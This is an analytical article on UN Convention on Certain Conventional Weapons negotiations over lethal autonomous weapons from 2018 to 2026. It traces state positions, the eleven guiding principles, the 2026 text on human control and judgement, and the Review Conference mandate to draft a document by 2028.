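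The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other specialists, told the meeting that nobody could guarantee that autonomous weapons would comply with IHL, and that there was "absolutely no evidence" for predictions that they would do so later (ICRAC 2018). This objection is stronger against confident forecasts than against the American examples, some of which concern weapons that armies had used for decades.

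The International Committee of the Red Cross raised an objection that better sensors cannot resolve. Its ethics paper, an extract of which the Arms Control Association published, discusses the loss of human agency in decisions to use force, the spreading of moral responsibility and the loss of human dignity. The committee thought these concerns might rule out autonomous weapons that target people. They might also limit those that target objects, depending on the danger to human life. On this view, a machine could wrong the people it kills even if it never hit a civilian. The argument is much weaker against a system that shoots down rockets, and one approach that delegates discussed distinguished weapons aimed at people from weapons aimed at equipment.

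When critics called a treaty premature, Acheson replied that opponents had made the same complaint about treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. She added that waiting until armies had deployed the weapons would defeat the purpose, which was to prevent them. Her reply works best for weapons that do not yet exist. For those already in service, governments had to decide which ones to keep, which required some agreement on definitions.

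### China's ban on use

On 13 April, the last day of the spring session, China said it wanted to negotiate a CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The campaign added China to its list of supporters of a ban, with an asterisk. The delegation had confirmed to the campaign that it did not want to ban development or production. Under such a protocol, a state could design, test and mass-produce these weapons, and would have them ready if it ever decided to break the rule. China had earlier named as its model the protocol on blinding lasers, which bans use and transfer but not manufacture.

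China's definition narrowed the ban further. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) lists the five characteristics in China's April position paper: the weapon is lethal, it operates without human intervention or control during the whole task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

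A weapon with an off switch would therefore not count, and neither would one that could tell soldiers from civilians. The artillery round meets the third condition but probably not the fourth, and it does not learn. China still used the same criteria years later, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) stresses that a weapon must meet all five. Since IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks, a ban on using such weapons would add very little to existing law.

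Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, noted that the Chinese air force announced a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day as the proposal. She suggested that China might be keeping its options open while putting pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion matters more. But she thought the Chinese military was unlikely to use uncontrolled weapons, because it values centralised command and hesitates to give even its officers much freedom.

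### Who blocked a stronger mandate

Gill's first draft, which he circulated on the evening of Wednesday 29 August, recommended another ten days of talks. Supporters of a treaty had two days to change this and failed. Acheson blamed Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States for blocking anything beyond a discussion mandate, and Busby and Cuthbertson named the same five countries in their newspaper report. The official report records only that "some delegations" wanted to keep the existing mandate and that others thought it flexible enough.

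This list differs from the campaign's list of states that explicitly rejected new law in April, which consisted of France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table combines the campaign's April and May lists with Acheson's reports from August.

| State | New law, April–May | Declaration, late August | Named as blocking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Explicitly rejected | Proposed it | No |
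| United Kingdom | Explicitly rejected | Open to discussing it | No |
| Israel | Explicitly rejected | Preferred further discussion | Yes |
| Russia | Explicitly rejected | Opposed | Yes |
| United States | Explicitly rejected | Opposed | Yes |
| Australia | Listed as opposed | Apparently in favour | Yes |
| South Korea | Listed as opposed | No position given | Yes |

The lists are based on different questions. France and Britain rejected a treaty but were willing to consider a declaration, so they would not appear on a list of states that would accept only more discussion.

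The evidence is strongest for the United States and Russia. The United States defended existing law and opposed a ban in its working papers, and Russia told the General Assembly that autumn that the subject was "extremely premature and speculative". The evidence for Israel and South Korea comes mostly from campaigners and observers. ICT4Peace (2018) grouped these two countries with Australia and the United States, and listed Russia separately.

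Australia's position on a declaration is unclear. Acheson counted it among the apparent supporters on 30 August and among the blocking states five days later. It may have liked the idea of a declaration but refused to write one into the mandate, or she may have misjudged its position the first time. In October, Australia told the General Assembly that the group had no definition yet and that it hoped for progress through "continued discussions in 2019", which fits either explanation. The result did not depend on Australia, because a single objection was enough to block agreement. Once Russia and the United States had announced that they would reject a negotiating mandate, other governments with doubts did not have to say whether they would have blocked it themselves.

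### The mandate for 2019

The group recommended ten days of meetings in 2019, despite a suggestion to cut them to five. The CCW parties made the decision at their annual meeting of 21–23 November. Ten days earlier the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called on states to ban weapons that could target and attack people by themselves, describing them as "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". More than 80 national statements at the meeting mentioned the need to continue the talks, and no state opposed this, according to a campaign statement that Human Rights Watch published.

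The parties continued the talks under a discussion mandate, but for only seven days because of Russia. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) gives the dates as 25–29 March and 20–21 August 2019. The group therefore had two days in August to finish its next report, although a full week had barely been enough in 2018.

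## The eleven principles of 2019 and the attempts at rules since

In 2019 the expert group added an eleventh principle, on the interaction between people and machines. The CCW parties adopted all eleven at their annual meeting that November, as an annex to the meeting's final report. They dropped "possible" from the title but kept the statement that the principles were "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

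### The new clause (c)

Under the new clause, human-machine interaction "should ensure" that any use of weapons based on these technologies complies with applicable international law, in particular IHL. The interaction "may take various forms" and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. When deciding how much interaction a weapon needs and of what quality, states should consider, among other things, "the operational context", what the complete system is like and what it can do.

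The clause on human-machine interaction follows the one on human responsibility, so (a) and (b) keep their letters and the rest move down by one. Accountability moves from (c) to (d), weapons reviews from (d) to (e), and so on to the statement about the CCW, from (j) to (k). "Principle (c)" therefore means accountability in a paper from 2018 and human-machine interaction in a later one.

Article 36 thought the addition was useful because it ties the human role to compliance with the law and implies that different weapons and settings may need different kinds of human involvement. But the clause sets no minimum for that involvement. A government can count design and testing as interaction, since these are stages of a weapon's life. The group also noted that "operational context" could mean one particular attack or something as broad as use at sea, and called the clause "a placeholder for more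 substantial work elsewhere".

The clause is also close to circular, because it defines enough interaction as whatever makes the use of the weapon lawful, and IHL already required lawful use. A government that trusts its engineers could conclude that a munition searching 200 square kilometres for a day needs no supervision. Clause (c) would require the government to consider the size of the area, but not to reduce it or to let anyone recall the weapon.

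Delegations could all accept the word "interaction", but they could not have agreed on much more. According to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), many of them argued that compliance with IHL required meaningful human control, while others doubted that "human control" was a useful focus at all. Several thought that control depended on being able to intervene after activation. Others replied that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene, and that many weapons already in service cannot be supervised in real time.

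### A political declaration after all

France and Germany also promoted the eleven principles outside the CCW, through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a network of governments the two countries had launched. The Alliance issued a declaration with the principles attached, in which it encouraged states to promote their "worldwide application" and work on their "further elaboration and expansion".

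Article 36 objected that the content had not changed, and that the new label let France and Germany argue that they had kept their promise to work for a political declaration. The objection is well founded, because the declaration the two countries proposed in 2017 would have affirmed human control over autonomous weapons, and the eleven principles do not. The Alliance's introduction calls for the production, use and transfer of such weapons to be grounded in international law and "state-control", but a state can control its arsenal without any person controlling a particular attack.

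Still, a declaration by willing governments needed no consensus in Geneva, and it could reach countries that had not joined the CCW. The Alliance also went beyond the principles by calling on states to help the expert group develop "an effective and comprehensive normative and operational framework", meaning rules and practical measures. The Alliance's declaration was a reasonable way to publicise the principles, but a poor substitute for the declaration proposed in 2017.

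### From commentaries to a new mandate

In 2019, delegations discussed putting the principles into practice at national level. In 2020 the group's next chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, collected national commentaries on how to apply them and looked for common ground. A weakness of this method was that each government was interpreting a text it had accepted partly because it was vague.

In the 2019 discussions, delegations reaffirmed clause (b), on human responsibility, and held that people could exercise this responsibility at various stages of a weapon's life. But one view was that a human judgement remains valid only if it is made reasonably close in time to an attack. The GGE on LAWS summary also records disagreement about whether autonomy could leave a gap in accountability.

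The expert group made little further progress on the principles, and in 2021 it failed to agree on substantive conclusions for that year's Review Conference, a meeting the parties hold about every five years to review the treaty.

In 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that the group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", along with other possible measures, "without prejudging its nature". Elements are the building blocks of an agreement, and an instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments could work on the content without first settling whether it would bind them. In 2018 Germany had tried to point the group towards an unspecified "Outcome Document", and five years later all the parties accepted an equally open formula.

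Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, held thirty days of formal meetings. He worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as governments commented.

### The text of September 2026

The final session ended much like the one in 2018. On Friday 4 September, Robert in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that keeps the official date from changing while talks continue. The report is dated that Friday, but 128 countries reached agreement on Saturday, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

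In den Bosch outlined the contents the following week, at a meeting to prepare for the Seventh Review Conference. The table compares his outline, taken from a United Nations transcript, with the earlier principles. It also draws on remarks that Armenia and Türkiye made during the final session.

| Subject | 2018 | 2019 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | None | None | A working one |
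| IHL | (a) | (a) | Applies, with related prohibitions and regulations |
| Responsibility and accountability | (b), (c) | (b), (d) | Kept, with related measures |
| Human role in using the weapon | No separate clause | (c) | Control and human judgement required for compliance with the law |
| Legal reviews | (d) | (e) | Kept; Türkiye reads the duty as limited to each state's existing obligations |
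| Security and proliferation | (e) | (f) | Armenia regretted that the draft of 3 September did not cover transfers |
| Risk | (f) | (g) | Measures at several stages of the weapon's life |
| Upholding the law, anthropomorphism, peaceful uses, the CCW as forum | (g)–(j) | (h)–(k) | Not in the chair's outline |

In paragraph 25 of the report, the group gives a new definition of an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

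Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch read out the understandings behind this wording, which are recorded in a United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. A government therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the definition by saying it built the weapon for something else. The definition is also much wider than China's in 2018. China welcomed the report but could keep its own criteria, because the group adopted the definition only as a working one.

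The definition excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation. If they choose only a class of target, and the weapon picks among whatever fits, the definition applies. The Swedish artillery round is a borderline case. Firing it at a tank column that a scout has just reported seems to fall under the exception, but firing it at a road where tanks are likely to appear does not. The round can be used either way, so a test based on capability probably includes it.

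Aurel Sari raises a different problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Earlier drafts described the components as "functionally integrated", which limited the definition to parts that a weapon needs in order to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, for example, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch said that the new wording, "operating together", meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third system attack it, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new wording could make a sensor part of a weapons system merely because it can contribute to an attack, and might bring it under the duty of legal review. It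 is unclear whether the group intended this.

### Control, and the last fifteen hours

The ten principles used the word "control" only for military command. The 2026 text requires "control and human judgement", combining the word campaigners had used in 2018, "control", with the one the United States had preferred, "judgement". It also specifies how people exercise both, and requires that they can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The chair's outline ties control to the law applicable in armed conflict, so the group seems again to have left out policing.

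The draft had been stronger. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) drew attention to the draft's requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 3 September, in den Bosch removed a different paragraph, which Austria said had dealt with manufacturing among other things. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript of that day's meeting, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it is the language of treaties, but "should" might weaken duties that states already had, so he left the matter to possible future negotiations. Switzerland and Brazil then warned against further diluting the text, which Switzerland called the minimum basis for moving forward.

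More deletions still followed. The United States and Russia forced out several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) relayed what was apparently the same report, which relied on anonymous sources. According to Yu, diplomats from the two countries also removed the words "predictable and reliable" during the last fifteen hours.

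Other evidence partly supports the story. Austria complained on the record that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, without naming them. In den Bosch's outline of the final text also mentions understanding a weapon's effects but not predictability or reliability. If the report is right, the group requires human judgement in general but does not require a person to check each target a machine has chosen. Austria, Brazil and Chile had wanted control over this step in 2018.

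Before the adoption, Türkiye recorded a narrow reading of the text. It held that the paragraphs with "must" only reflect duties that states already have, and that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Other governments can read the text differently. Türkiye's first point is consistent with the group's practice in 2018, when it reserved "must" for clauses that largely repeated existing law.

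### Who had moved since 2018

Counts of supporters rose quickly in the last year of the talks, but they do not all measure the same thing:

- **September 2025:** 42 states declared, through Brazil, that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.
- **August 2026:** Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the campaign now calls itself, counted over 70 states that had said this, 66 of them CCW parties.
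- **7 September 2026:** The figure was 76, including 70 parties, in a campaign count given in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).
- **29 October 2026:** In a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states voted for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Five voted against and nine abstained.
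- **November 2026:** The campaign counted 98 states in favour of a treaty, as the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announces.

The October vote is the best evidence of how governments behave when they have to take a side, but it overstates support for a treaty because "an instrument" could also be a declaration. The campaign's figure of 98 is closer to a count of treaty supporters and can be compared with the 32 governments it had listed in May 2018 as wanting new international law.

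The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea cast the five votes against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Lex International. The table compares this vote and the statements of September and October 2026 with what eight governments said in 2018, or what campaigners reported about them that year.

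| State | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Listed as opposed to negotiating new law; apparently favoured a declaration | Co-sponsored a proposal to negotiate a protocol |
| France | Rejected a treaty; proposed a declaration | Could accept the 3 September draft, but stressed that it was not a treaty; did not vote against negotiations |
| United Kingdom | Rejected a treaty | Wanted a new mandate that built on the September text; did not vote against |
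| Australia | Listed as opposed | Broadly supported the 3 September draft; did not vote against |
| South Korea | Listed as opposed | Ready to accept the 3 September draft; did not vote against |
| Israel | Rejected a treaty | Voted against |
| Russia | Rejected a treaty and a declaration | Voted against; saw no convincing case for new restrictions |
| United States | Rejected a treaty and a declaration | Voted against |

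Belgium made the clearest change. The four governments below it in the table had at least stopped joining the United States and Russia in opposing any negotiation. But a state that did not vote against the resolution may have abstained, and accepting a text that creates no legal duty falls far short of wanting a treaty. Russia had hardly changed its arguments. It told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully, that autonomous weapons have great advantages and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

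Even Russia and the United States may have shifted their positions a little. Both opposed a political declaration in 2018. By October 2026, Løvold wrote, they had made clear that they preferred voluntary "guidelines" to a protocol, which suggests that they could accept a non-binding text.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended in 2023 that states conclude a treaty by 2026. According to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it would prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL. The Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was the last realistic chance to start on such a treaty before his deadline.

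Austria and Brazil again asked for negotiations, this time joined by Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They proposed twenty-five days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, circulated a slower version with fifteen days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. It kept the essential goal of a "draft protocol", which would be a treaty.

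The parties did not accept this. They agreed on Saturday 21 November, a day late, to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left it to the expert group to recommend whether the document should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

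Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The favourable view has some merit, because the 2018 mandate was only to continue discussions and the 2023 mandate was to produce elements, whereas the parties have now set a date for a document. "Elaborate" can also mean drafting a treaty, as it did in 2019 when the General Assembly set up the committee that wrote the UN convention against cybercrime, although that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention.

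Stop Killer Robots criticized a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that states were putting off the problem for two more years, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The critics' strongest evidence is that the expert group works by consensus, so any government that rejects a treaty can also block a recommendation to make the document binding.
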